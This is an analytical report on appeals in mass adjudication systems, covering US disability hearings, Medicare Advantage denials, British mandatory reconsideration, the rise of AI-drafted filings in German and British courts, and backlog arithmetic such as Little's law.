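# Appeal capacity for automated decisions: what mass adjudication teaches about backlogs, reversals and quality control

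## Appeals in systems that decide millions of cases

Mass adjudication means deciding very large numbers of individual cases under one set of rules. Benefit agencies do it with disability claims, and immigration authorities do it with visas and asylum. Health insurers and online platforms do something similar when they approve treatment or remove posts. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), a primer for the US Congress, describes adjudication in US law as binding agency action that settles a particular person's claim or dispute. Rulemaking, by contrast, is forward-looking and covers whole classes of unnamed people. An agency makes a rule when it sets out which clinical findings prove a disabling back condition, and it adjudicates when it refuses one claimant because the file lacks those findings.

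US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, as Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues point out in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions alone made about 12 million social security decisions a year, according to Thomas and Tomlinson's *Mapping current issues in administrative justice* (2017). Claimants asked the department to reconsider about 300,000 of them and took about 150,000 to a tribunal. Procedures vary considerably between systems. US immigration courts hold trial-like hearings. Officials who decide veterans' benefits must help the veteran build the claim, and no government lawyer opposes it. Consular officers decide millions of visa applications a year after short interviews, with few procedural protections.

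Software now does part or all of the deciding in some of these systems. An automated decision is one that software makes, or that a person makes mainly by adopting what software recommends. A decision is adverse if it refuses, removes or reduces what the person sought or already had. To appeal is to ask a more senior official, a tribunal or a court to review and change an adverse decision. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to appeal and get a wrong decision corrected. It can be poor even where the formal right of appeal is generous.

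### One appeal chain: US disability benefits

To qualify for US disability benefits, a worker must be unable to do any substantial paid work because of a medical condition that will probably end in death or last at least 12 months. A state agency makes the first decision on paper, under standards that the federal Social Security Administration sets. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, usually by different staff at the same agency. If refused again, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Social Security official who takes evidence from the claimant directly, with no lawyer arguing the government's side.

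After the judge's decision, a claimant can ask the Appeals Council, also part of Social Security, to review the case, but the Council can decline. Claimants can request review of a judge's dismissal as well as a refusal of benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council Requests for Review FY 2025*. After the Council, a claimant can sue in federal court. The same five levels appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), so the chain has barely changed in half a century.

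Social Security's figures for fiscal 2025, the year that ended in September 2025, give the workload at each level:

| Level | Who decides | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | State agency | 2,246,542 | 36% allowed |
| Reconsideration | State agency, usually different staff | 584,625 | 16% allowed |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge | 277,740 | 50% allowed |
| Appeals Council | Social Security reviewers | 83,759 | 1% allowed, 15% remanded |
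| Federal court | Federal judge | 13,587 | 65% remanded |

A remand orders a case sent back for a new decision, without settling who wins. On these percentages, the courts sent back about 8,800 cases and the Appeals Council about 12,600. The claimants had already been refused three or four times, and now had to wait for another decision. Lawsuits make work for the agency even when it wins. For each new suit, the Council's staff must assemble an administrative record with a copy of the claims folder, according to the Social Security Administration's *National New Court Cases and Court Remand Activity FY 2025*.

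The table counts decisions issued in one year and does not follow one group of people from the 2.2 million initial decisions to the 13,587 court decisions. A hearing decision from March 2025 may concern a claim that the state agency first refused in 2023. Finding out what became of a group requires tracking claims filed in the same year until they are resolved. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) does this for the companion benefit for people with little money. Its tables show claims filed from 2011 to 2024 as they stood in mid-2025, and according to a note, the totals can change until every appeal is final. The one-year figures do show how the number of decisions compares across stages. For every thousand initial decisions, Social Security and the courts issued 260 reconsiderations, 124 hearing decisions and 6 court decisions.

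The 50% at the hearing level is a reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision in the appellant's favour. It differs from the error rate, the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals. The error rate cannot be worked out from the table because most refusals never reach a judge and those that do are not a random selection. The parties in *Mathews* quoted reversal rates for the same system ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

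### What an appeal is for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct the decision in a case, so that someone wrongly denied a benefit receives it, usually with back payments. Thomas and Tomlinson give several reasons why British tribunals are well placed to do this. Tribunals devote more resources to each case than the officials who make the first decision. Those officials have no legal background, work fast to meet performance targets, and rely on a claim form or an interview. Tribunal members can question the appellant in person, and they know that a higher tribunal may read their reasons.

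An appeal also gives the person a hearing, which matters even to someone who loses. A claimant who has dealt only with forms and letters can put their case to an official who has to listen and explain the result. Australian law recognises this in its objectives for the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. As well as speed and cost, the objectives cover being fair and just, being accessible to people with diverse needs, and promoting public trust.

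The original decision-maker can also learn from appeals. If tribunals keep overturning refusals for the same reason, the fault probably lies in the guidance or training, and correcting it helps people who never appealed. The Australian objectives include better government decision-making for this reason. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests in *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020) that appeal bodies have a standing channel to the officials who write the rules, so that a rule can settle a recurring issue.

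Thomas and Tomlinson found in 2017 that British departments' use of tribunal feedback was patchy. The Department for Work and Pensions had run a pilot in which tribunals gave the key reason for allowing an appeal and the department passed it on to its decision-makers, who found it helpful. The Home Office, which runs immigration, claimed to take account of tribunal feedback but routinely challenged its defeats. Even a willing department has trouble drawing general lessons from 150,000 appeals a year, particularly when judges approach similar cases differently.

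The purposes of an appeal system compete for reviewers' time. A quick review on paper may correct the most cases per reviewer, but it gives nobody a hearing. Careful written reasons help the agency learn, but they lengthen the queue. ACUS therefore advises agencies to decide what their appeals are for, publish the answer, and choose the scope and standard of review to fit. This advice is sensible, and it also matters to outsiders judging a system, because a tribunal with a high output may serve one purpose well and the others badly.

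### How much process is due

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that people are entitled to by statute as property. The Constitution doesn't specify how much process is due. The modern answer comes from two Supreme Court cases decided six years apart.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) arose in New York City. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare would discuss it with the recipient and then recommend ending the payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask for a review and could object in writing. A full hearing was available only after the money had stopped. The Court ruled that a hearing had to come first, because a person on welfare has nothing else to live on. A wrongful cut-off leaves that person destitute during the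 wait and, for the same reason, hardly able to fight the case. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to have:

- notice of the reasons in good time
- a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses
- a lawyer, if the recipient could find one
- an impartial decision-maker, who relies only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing and gives reasons

New York had argued that holding hearings after benefits ended saved money because most people do not challenge a termination. The Court agreed that earlier hearings would cost more, but held that the recipient's need and the state's interest in not cutting people off by mistake outweighed the cost.

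*Mathews* had the opposite outcome. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He sued for a *Goldberg* hearing before the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him and set out a test that still applies. Courts must weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguard would require.

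Applying the test to Eldridge, the Court expected the loss of disability benefits to hurt less than the loss of welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. It reasoned that the main question was medical and could usually be decided from doctors' written reports. It also reasoned that hearings would be expensive, because nearly everyone would ask for one if the payments continued in the meantime. The Court added that money spent on protecting people who probably do not qualify may in the end leave less for those who do. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family slept in one bed.

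The Court explained in the majority opinion that due process rules respond to the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions. In a large system, a procedure can therefore satisfy the Constitution and still fail many people, as long as they are a small share of the total.

Both decisions also assume that fairness consists of giving individuals opportunities they may choose to use. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) is mainly about American civil courts, but it revisits two critics from the 1970s who doubted this assumption for benefit claims. Judge Henry Friendly thought adversarial hearings were poorly suited to "mass administrative justice", with its many thousands of hearings a month, and proposed that the official in charge should investigate instead. The law professor Jerry Mashaw went further, arguing that most welfare claimants were in no position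 to act as anyone's adversary. He wanted the agency itself to set standards of accuracy, audit its decisions continually, and send training or staff wherever errors recurred, which would make the agency rather than the claimant responsible for finding mistakes. Experience since then has supported the critics more than *Goldberg*'s premise that court-like rights would make decisions accurate. Ames and colleagues conclude that mass adjudication has struggled to reach an adequate level of accuracy, and that agencies have spent years trading quality against quantity.

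### Cheap decisions and costly review

In *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, officials' time limited both the first decision and the review, so an agency could refuse only as many people as its staff could process. Software removes that limit on refusals. Once a system is running, another decision takes almost no staff time, while a proper appeal still needs someone to read the file, hear the appellant and write reasons. Automation also encourages agencies to make more decisions. An agency that used to re-examine each recipient every few years can check all of them every month, and every check could produce an adverse result.

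A milder version of the imbalance appears where technology only assists officials. Robles (2026) quotes an agency official in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* as saying that complete medical records now reach Social Security within seconds or minutes, which shortens the processing of claims. Hearings still take 265 days on average, which the agency calls the lowest figure in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

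The number of appeals is the number of decisions, times the share that are adverse, times the appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that people appeal). If an agency doubles its decisions and nothing else changes, its appeals double too. Its appeal capacity, the number of appeals it can properly decide in a given period, stays the same until someone pays to expand it. Better software could reduce the problem by wrongly refusing fewer people, and the savings on first decisions could pay for reviewers, but buying the software doesn't guarantee either.

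The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an automated system makes 10 million decisions a year, of which 1.2 million (12%) are adverse, and 10% of those adverse decisions are wrong. Suppose also that people have some sense of whether the decision against them was mistaken, so 25% of people with a wrong adverse decision appeal, compared with 8% of people with a correct one.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | All adverse decisions |
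|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 120,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Appeal rate | 25% | 8% | 9.7% |
| Appeals a year | 30,000 | 86,400 | 116,400 |

This system approves 88% of cases, and fewer than one in ten of the people it refuses appeal. It still produces 116,400 appeals a year, about two-fifths of the number of cases that Social Security's judges decided in fiscal 2025. Changing the software's threshold so that it refuses 13% of cases instead of 12% would add 100,000 refusals and, at the same appeal rate, 9,700 appeals. The example leaves out wrong approvals, which rarely lead to an appeal because the person who benefits has no reason to complain. Even among the 120,000 wrong refusals, reviewers see only 30,000, and the other 90,000 stand because nobody appeals them.

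## Who appeals and who does not

The number of appeals equals the number of decisions, multiplied by the share that are adverse, multiplied by the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. An agency or insurer has considerable control over the first two, because it chooses how often to check people and how strictly to apply its rules. The appeal rate depends on the people it refuses and on how much effort an appeal takes. An increase in appeals can come from any of the three, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

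### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health programme for older people and some younger disabled people. About 33 million of them belong to Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run. Nearly all need the insurer's approval, known as prior authorization, before certain expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, gives a figure for each term of the formula. The last row of the table shows their product.

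| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinations | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
| Share denied in full or in part | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Appeals | about 373,000 | about 468,000 |

Appeals rose by a quarter in one year, mainly because insurers denied a larger share of requests. The appeal rate slipped that year, but its overall rise since 2019 has also added to the number of appeals. In 2019 patients and their doctors appealed only 7.5% of denials. At that rate, the 4.1 million denials of 2024 would have produced some 160,000 fewer appeals.

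Insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or roughly 377,000. Another 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed. The share of those that were wrong could differ from 80.7%, since people who appeal are not a random selection and some first requests lacked the right documents.

Appeal rates varied widely between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser's doctors may settle more disputes informally because Kaiser, unlike most insurers, generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group. People also do not appeal most where they are most likely to win. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, patients and suppliers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, according to KFF's figures for 2022. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment, such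 as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, but won 63.9% of those appeals.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appealed denials were overturned in 2025, with a range from 40% at Kaiser to more than 90% at Centene. This figure and the much higher one for 2024 do not show a trend, because they were calculated differently. The 2024 figure pools appeals from across Medicare Advantage. For 2025, KFF collected percentages that the six largest insurers had posted on their websites, covering only non-urgent requests. The insurers did not have to disclose how many appeals lay behind each percentage, so KFF weighted them by membership. Kaiser's low percentage therefore counts in proportion to its millions of members, even if hardly any of them appealed, in which case it would have little effect on a pooled figure.

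### Automatic forwarding

A Medicare Advantage appeal goes first to the insurer that issued the denial. If the insurer upholds its decision, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer. No such rule applies in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers cover people on low incomes, or in the plans that individuals buy through the federal insurance marketplace. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace plans.

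The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the forwarding rule accounts for part of this gap. If an outsider will review every denial an insurer upholds, the insurer has a reason to check weak denials carefully first. Without the rule, it can expect many patients to give up after losing once. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the three markets cover different patients and treatments. The same data also contain an exception, since UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, where cases are not forwarded automatically.

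Forwarding requires more capacity at the second stage because it raises the appeal rate there to 100%, and insurers fully upheld about 90,000 denials in 2024. It does not help the large majority of patients who never make the first appeal.

### What moves the appeal rate

Scholars of public administration divide the burden of dealing with an agency into learning costs (working out the rules), compliance costs (doing the paperwork) and psychological costs (bearing the stress). Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, combine this scheme with a simple economic model in which people apply when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. The model roughly describes how large populations behave, though individuals often depart from it.

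Whether people appeal depends first on the notice of refusal. A person whose letter gives only a code and a standard phrase can't judge whether the decision was wrong or what evidence would answer it. Clear reasons should encourage people with good cases to appeal and discourage some with hopeless ones, so the total number of appeals could rise or fall. If the only problem is a missing document, a notice that names it lets the doctor send it at once, which may prevent an appeal.

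Deadlines exclude more people than the law requires. British benefit claimants normally have one month to challenge a decision, but they may be able to make a late request for up to 13 months. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council (AJC), cites advisers who said that claimants do not know this and that many assume they cannot challenge a decision after the first month.

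Fees reduce appeals quickly, and an agency with a payment system can introduce them at short notice. But a flat fee deters people who cannot afford it as well as people with weak cases. Schmitz and colleagues point out that such obstacles fall hardest on people who are poor or unused to digital services, and that many jurisdictions forbid charging for welfare applications.

A representative can tell someone that a refusal is worth appealing and then do most of the work on the appeal. In an opinion piece for the Law Society of Scotland, Wood puts the success rate of British benefit appeals before 2013 at about 40%, and at around 70% for claimants with representation. Some of that difference must come from advisers choosing strong cases. Help is also scarce in social security law. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in the field, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary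 paper from the Bundestag (2026).

In disability and health cases, the condition that entitles someone to help also makes it harder to pursue a claim or appeal. Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026), in *Social Security unraveling*, interviewed 52 advocates for US disability claimants after the Social Security Administration cut more than 7,100 jobs. They heard several accounts of terminally ill clients who died before receiving benefits they qualified for. A paralegal in Boston said each case now took more of her time, so her organisation could accept fewer. The interviews concern claims as well as appeals, but both depend on the same advocates.

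A long wait can deter people from appealing. A patient who needs a hospital bed this week gains little from winning in three months. *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026), by the British law firm didlaw, advises workers in disputes with employers to consider settling because a five-day hearing in south London would probably not take place until 2029. A long wait can also attract appeals if the appellant keeps the money in the meantime, as the Supreme Court feared in *Mathews*.

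### Mandatory reconsideration in Britain

Britain added a compulsory stage to its benefit appeals in October 2013, and the number of appeals fell sharply. Until then, a claimant could lodge an appeal with the Department for Work and Pensions, which had made the decision. Under the new rules, the claimant first has to ask the department for a "mandatory reconsideration". An official telephones the claimant to talk through the decision and invite more evidence, according to *New appeals rules and procedures*, a guide by the charity Child Poverty Action Group. A claimant who loses again has to lodge any appeal directly with the courts service.

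DWP stated in *Mandatory Reconsiderations, requests and decisions to October 2014, Great Britain* that mandatory reconsideration was meant to resolve disputes early and reduce unnecessary demand on tribunals. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds is forwarded automatically to the next stage, whereas a British claimant has to start again to appeal further. JUSTICE and AJC found the two British stages confusing, slow and often extremely stressful, partly because claimants must explain their reasons and supply their evidence twice.

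Benefits and Work's *80% fall in social security appeals* takes these totals from the annual report of the senior judge who heads the tribunals:

| Year (April to March) | Appeals lodged |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 507,131 |
| 2013–14 | 524,606 |
| 2014–15 | 108,335 |

The middle year mixes seven months under the old rules with five under the new. Comparing the same quarter in successive years avoids that problem and gives nearly the same result. Claimants lodged 79% fewer appeals in January to March 2014 than a year earlier.

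Mandatory reconsideration probably doesn't explain the annual fall in appeals as fully as Benefits and Work, an advice website for claimants, suggested when it attributed the fall almost entirely to that change. The website's 2014 article *Massive collapse in ESA appeal numbers* also cites a huge backlog in assessing claimants for disability benefits. Fewer assessments meant fewer decisions to appeal, and the appeal rate fell too. But the backlog can't explain why numbers stayed low. JUSTICE and AJC report about 160,000 appeals in 2019–20, less than a third of the peak.

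Appeals may have fallen because the department corrected its own mistakes, because the telephone call persuaded people that the refusal was right, or because people gave up. The first two would be good news and the third bad, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Appeals fell by about 416,000 between the last two years in the table. If 40% of the missing appeals would have succeeded, as Wood's figure for the old system implies, the department would have had to correct some 166,000 extra decisions a year at the new stage for claimants to do as well as before. The real requirement was lower, because part of the fall came from the assessment backlog, but it was still large enough that nobody should count the fall in appeals as a success without knowing what happened to the people who stopped.

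### Appeals written with AI

Most of the obstacles above are matters of effort, which AI tools reduce. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter in plain language, find the rule behind it and draft an objection in minutes. At the 2024 level of denials, each percentage-point rise in the Medicare Advantage appeal rate would add about 41,000 appeals.

The closest evidence on benefits comes from Germany. The social court in Duisburg, which hears benefit disputes for an area of 2.3 million people, received 1,080 applications for urgent rulings in 2025, up 53% from 705. An urgent ruling settles matters provisionally while the main lawsuit continues. In its annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026), the court attributes much of the increase to people without lawyers using AI. Ordinary lawsuits rose by only 10%. In *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, Sell (2026) reports continued growth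 nationally, using figures from welfare rights groups on jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support. From January to July 2026, objections to jobcentre decisions were up 31% on a year earlier, lawsuits 19% and urgent court cases 125%.

The rise in filings has possible explanations other than AI. One of the groups that Sell quotes blames jobcentres for deciding much more harshly, which would raise the share of adverse decisions and give people more reason to challenge them. The Duisburg court mentions that families brought mostly urgent cases over assistants for children in day care after a regional authority changed its approval practice. Harsher decisions and an easier way to complain would both produce the same rise in filings, and they may well have arrived together.

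Other countries have seen similar surges. Schmitz and colleagues searched government services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a change in demand. People sent more requests in 60% of the cases, the requests became longer or more complex in 90%, and both happened in half. Some letters to German social courts ran past 4,000 pages. The collection includes only cases that were publicly blamed on AI, so it can't establish how common the problem is or what caused it. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

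US federal courts provide the best data on quality, but the data cover lawsuits of all kinds, few of which resemble a benefits appeal. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million cases and found that people without lawyers brought 11.3% of civil suits before ChatGPT and 16.9% afterwards. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) separately found almost the same rise, concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their data can't prove AI was the cause. The objection is fair, and Cohen-Sasson makes no causal claim. However, the share of people suing without a lawyer fell in Social Security and immigration cases, the two categories closest to mass adjudication.

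Cohen-Sasson scored complaints for features common in AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour, because it was not possible to observe who had used a chatbot. Among complaints that people had written without a court template, those with high scores cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. There was no sign that they had a better chance of winning. A likely explanation is that a chatbot makes a weak claim look respectable without making it stronger. Staff in Duisburg regularly find arguments that rest on invented laws or judgments.

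Weak filings still take time to read. The German judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts must examine AI-written submissions as carefully as any others, so other people wait longer. Participants at a meeting of the Administrative Court User Group (2026) in England heard that AI use, especially by people without lawyers, was adding to the time court lawyers and judges spend on each case.

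Urgent procedures are the worst affected, because they let a case be heard ahead of others. In British employment tribunals, a dismissed worker can seek interim relief, an emergency order that may keep them on full pay until the full hearing. Applications have risen from about 20 a year to at least 20 a month. The Law Gazette reports that judges postpone other hearings to make room for these applications, though most of them fail. New guidance in June 2026 limited each interim relief hearing to three hours, including an hour for the judge to read the documents.

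### Wider access or swamped reviewers

Some of the people now filing were previously shut out. The Sozialgericht Duisburg says they use AI to overcome language barriers and the shortage of specialist lawyers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints with high AI scores came from people who had not appeared there before, compared with 70% of the others, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them. Even if the success rate stays the same, more people win when more people file. Many of the challenged decisions are wrong. According to figures Sell reports, between a quarter and a third of the objections to German jobcentres completed in 2025 succeeded at least in part. About half of those succeeded because the office had made an error or left something out.

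Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so a long, confused appeal takes time from someone else's good one. Interviewed for Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned that the surge in urgent cases could block the courts. The Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025) record that the tribunals' president, Judge Barry Clarke, understood why people without access to advice turn to AI but called the result a new form of pressure on the system. He linked this pressure to overcomplicated claims and inflated demands for compensation.

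So far the strain looks real but manageable. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects in their cases as moderate. In Duisburg, the pending caseload grew by 4.4% in 2025, while the average length of a lawsuit fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. The employment tribunals are in much worse condition, but their troubles started earlier. Complex claims, mainly about discrimination and whistleblowing, had already grown from about 30% to 60% of new cases over 10 to 15 years. An employment lawyer quoted in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* says the system has been short of resources for many years. These figures may soon be out of date, because nearly all the cases so far involve people who use AI to write text and then file it themselves. Software that also monitors decisions and files appeals would remove even that effort.

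Whether more appeals help depends heavily on the system that receives them. People who sue in US federal court without a lawyer seldom win, so making complaints easier to draft mostly adds cases that judges will dismiss. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reverse four in five challenged denials. A tool that prompted more patients to appeal would get treatment approved for many of them, even if the extra appeals succeeded only half as often.

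Governments are nevertheless considering fees. In November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee" (taz, 2026). A fee would reduce the number of applications, but partly by deterring people with no money, for whom the urgent procedure mainly exists. It would also do little to shorten the applications that others still send. The NRV instead proposes an assisted digital route into the courts. A form with guided questions and limited space would take longer to introduce than a fee, but it would prevent submissions as long as the 4,000-page letter while still letting the sender apply.

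## How backlogs form and why they last

Appeals that reviewers cannot decide at once join a backlog, which changes from one period to the next by simple arithmetic:

new backlog = old backlog + receipts − decisions

If receipts (the appeals that arrive in a given period) are 1,000 a week and reviewers decide 900, the backlog grows by 100 a week. If the agency hires enough reviewers after a year to decide 1,000 a week, the backlog stops growing, but 5,200 appeals are still waiting, and everyone who files later waits behind them. The backlog clears only if decisions exceed receipts for long enough, so it can last years longer than whatever caused it.

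A second formula connects the size of the queue with the time people spend in it. The operations researcher John Little proved it in 1961, and it carries the name Little's law:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 1,000 appeals arrive each week and each waits 30 weeks on average, about 30,000 are waiting at any moment. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whatever order reviewers take the cases in, but only as a long-run average in a roughly stable system. It is only a rough guide while a backlog is growing quickly.

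The third calculation is the time to clear, which equals the backlog divided by throughput (the number of appeals decided in a given period). With 30,000 appeals waiting and 1,000 decided a week, reviewers would need 30 weeks to finish if nobody else filed. If reviewers take cases in order, someone who files today will also wait about 30 weeks, even if others keep filing.

### Overload and chance

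Queues can form by chance even where there are enough reviewers, because several people may file on the same day. This matters more for a small tribunal. If it expects 40 appeals a month and people file independently of one another, the monthly number will typically vary by about 6 (the square root of 40), or 16%. US disability hearing offices together receive about 43,000 requests a month, so the same calculation gives a variation of about 208, or half of one percent.

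Pooling reduces the effect of chance further, since a judge with a free day can take a case from anywhere. In the standard mathematical model of many reviewers sharing one queue, the average number of cases waiting because of random variation is at most ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity that demand uses. Even at 99% of capacity, that is at most 99 cases. Real hearing offices are less flexible than the model, but chance can't explain a queue of several hundred thousand cases. Receipts must have exceeded decisions for months or years.

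A large system can't average out a cause that affects many people at once. When an agency tightens a rule, works through a pile of old claims or starts a new round of checks, thousands of people can receive refusals in the same few weeks. Changing a software setting can have the same effect overnight.

### Ten months of disability hearings

Social Security's hearing offices went through a surge of this kind in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The agency had abruptly stopped publishing detailed monthly hearing figures the month before, according to Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. The Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026) now gives figures through July 2026:

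| | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 50,999 | 53,003 | 40,428 | 41,763 |
| Decisions | 34,377 | 37,004 | 34,465 | 42,148 |
| Backlog at month's end | 295,148 | 334,649 | 357,771 | 362,272 |
| Judges on duty | 990 | 957 | 937 | 922 |
| Decisions per available judge per day | 1.56 | 1.83 | 1.99 | 2.06 |

Over the ten months, the first formula holds exactly: 278,526 + 431,983 − 348,237 = 362,272. The 431,983 receipts are an adjusted count, 168 lower than the raw total of 432,151. The 348,237 decisions include every case the offices closed, a broader count than the 277,740 disability decisions for fiscal 2025.

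The backlog grew by 30%, or about 84,000 cases, and nearly all the growth came before May. It peaked in June at 362,657, and in July decisions narrowly exceeded receipts for the first time in the fiscal year. The gap closed because, between October and July, the offices raised their output by 324 cases per working day and requests for hearings fell by 385. The drop in requests therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

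The rise in output is still impressive because fewer judges produced it. Each available judge decided 32% more cases per day in July than in October. Overtime explains part of the increase. The hearing offices logged about 8,400 overtime hours in October and 78,800 in July, roughly the working time of 400 full-time staff. It is doubtful that they can keep this up. In its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Social Security Administration plans to complete 26% more hearings that year while cutting overtime across the agency by more than a third. It expects better technology and processes to make up the difference.

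Romig and O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the staff cuts, attribute part of the growing backlog to the loss of judges. Social Security lost 13% of them between January 2025 and January 2026, along with hundreds of attorneys and paralegals, many of whom help judges prepare hearings and write decisions. If the missing judges had stayed and worked at the same rate as their colleagues, they would have decided roughly 50,000 more cases in these ten months, preventing about three-fifths of the growth. The true effect was probably smaller, though not trivial, because the same support staff would have had to serve more judges. In May 2025, the Social Security Administration's *FY 2026 President's Budget* had already forecast that the hearing backlog would grow to 347,000 by September 2026.

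At July's pace, the backlog equals 206 working days of decisions, or about 300 calendar days. Part of it is unavoidable because Social Security must normally give claimants at least 75 days' notice of a hearing. With about 1,200 requests arriving per calendar day, Little's law implies that this notice period alone keeps some 90,000 cases pending. The rest of the backlog could be reduced, but in July decisions exceeded new requests by only 385. If every month were like July, the offices would need 18 years to return to the backlog they had at the start of October. Even a monthly surplus equal to 5% of July's decisions would take more than three years to undo those nine months of growth.

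An agency can't raise its output quickly by hiring, either. A new claims representative or disability examiner usually takes two years to train, according to Romig and O'Connor. Social Security hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, so it will have few newly trained staff to replace those who leave next.

### Waves from one stage to the next

State agencies handle the first two stages of a disability claim. When they slow down, fewer cases reach the hearing offices, so the hearing backlog can shrink even if those offices haven't improved. This happened in 2023 and 2024. At a House Ways and Means Committee hearing (2023), subcommittee chairman Drew Ferguson said that more than one million people were waiting for an initial disability decision, for the first time in history. By September 2024 the figure was 1.18 million, while the hearing backlog had fallen to a 30-year low.

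The state agencies then worked through many of the waiting claims, and hearing requests rose. Social Security's budget figures only partly support the idea that faster initial decisions caused the rise.

| Thousands of cases | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claims completed | 2,229 | 2,361 | 2,258 |
| Reconsiderations completed | 514 | 605 | 712 |
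| Hearing requests | 363 | 414 | 495 |
| Hearing requests per completed reconsideration | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

In fiscal 2025 the state agencies completed 132,000 more initial claims than the year before, an increase of 6%. If hearing requests had grown in proportion, they would have risen by about 21,500. They rose by 51,000, so faster initial decisions account for about two-fifths of the increase. Allowing for delay makes that share smaller. A reconsideration took 241 days on average, and claimants have 60 days to appeal at each stage, so many people refused in fiscal 2025 did not ask for a hearing until fiscal 2026. The 6% increase in initial decisions would then account for about 25,000 of the 81,000 extra hearing requests that Social Security expected for that year.

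Hearing requests follow reconsiderations much more closely. The state agencies completed 18% more reconsiderations in fiscal 2025 and expected another 18% increase in fiscal 2026. In all three years, there were about seven hearing requests for every ten completed reconsiderations.

Reconsiderations increased partly because people requested them more often. Requests rose from 25 per hundred completed initial claims in fiscal 2024 to 27 in fiscal 2025, with 29 expected in fiscal 2026. Either the state agencies were refusing a larger share of claims or a larger share of refused claimants were appealing. Advocates for claimants have reported more frequent refusals, but these totals can't separate the two explanations. The surge in cases reaching the judges therefore came partly from older claims moving through the system and partly from more frequent disputes over claims.

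The distinction matters for planning because new disagreement may continue after the old work is finished. Social Security's plan for fiscal 2027 seems optimistic about new appeals. State agencies are to complete 313,000 more initial claims than in fiscal 2026, but the plan allows for only 20,000 more requests for reconsideration. At the ratios of the past two years, there would be 30,000 to 70,000 more requests than planned. Those would lead to another 20,000 to 50,000 hearing requests, many of them in the following year, while the planned reduction in the hearing backlog is only 26,000. A higher approval rate would reduce the number of appeals, but an agency that only speeds up refusals should expect to pay for more hearings about a year later.

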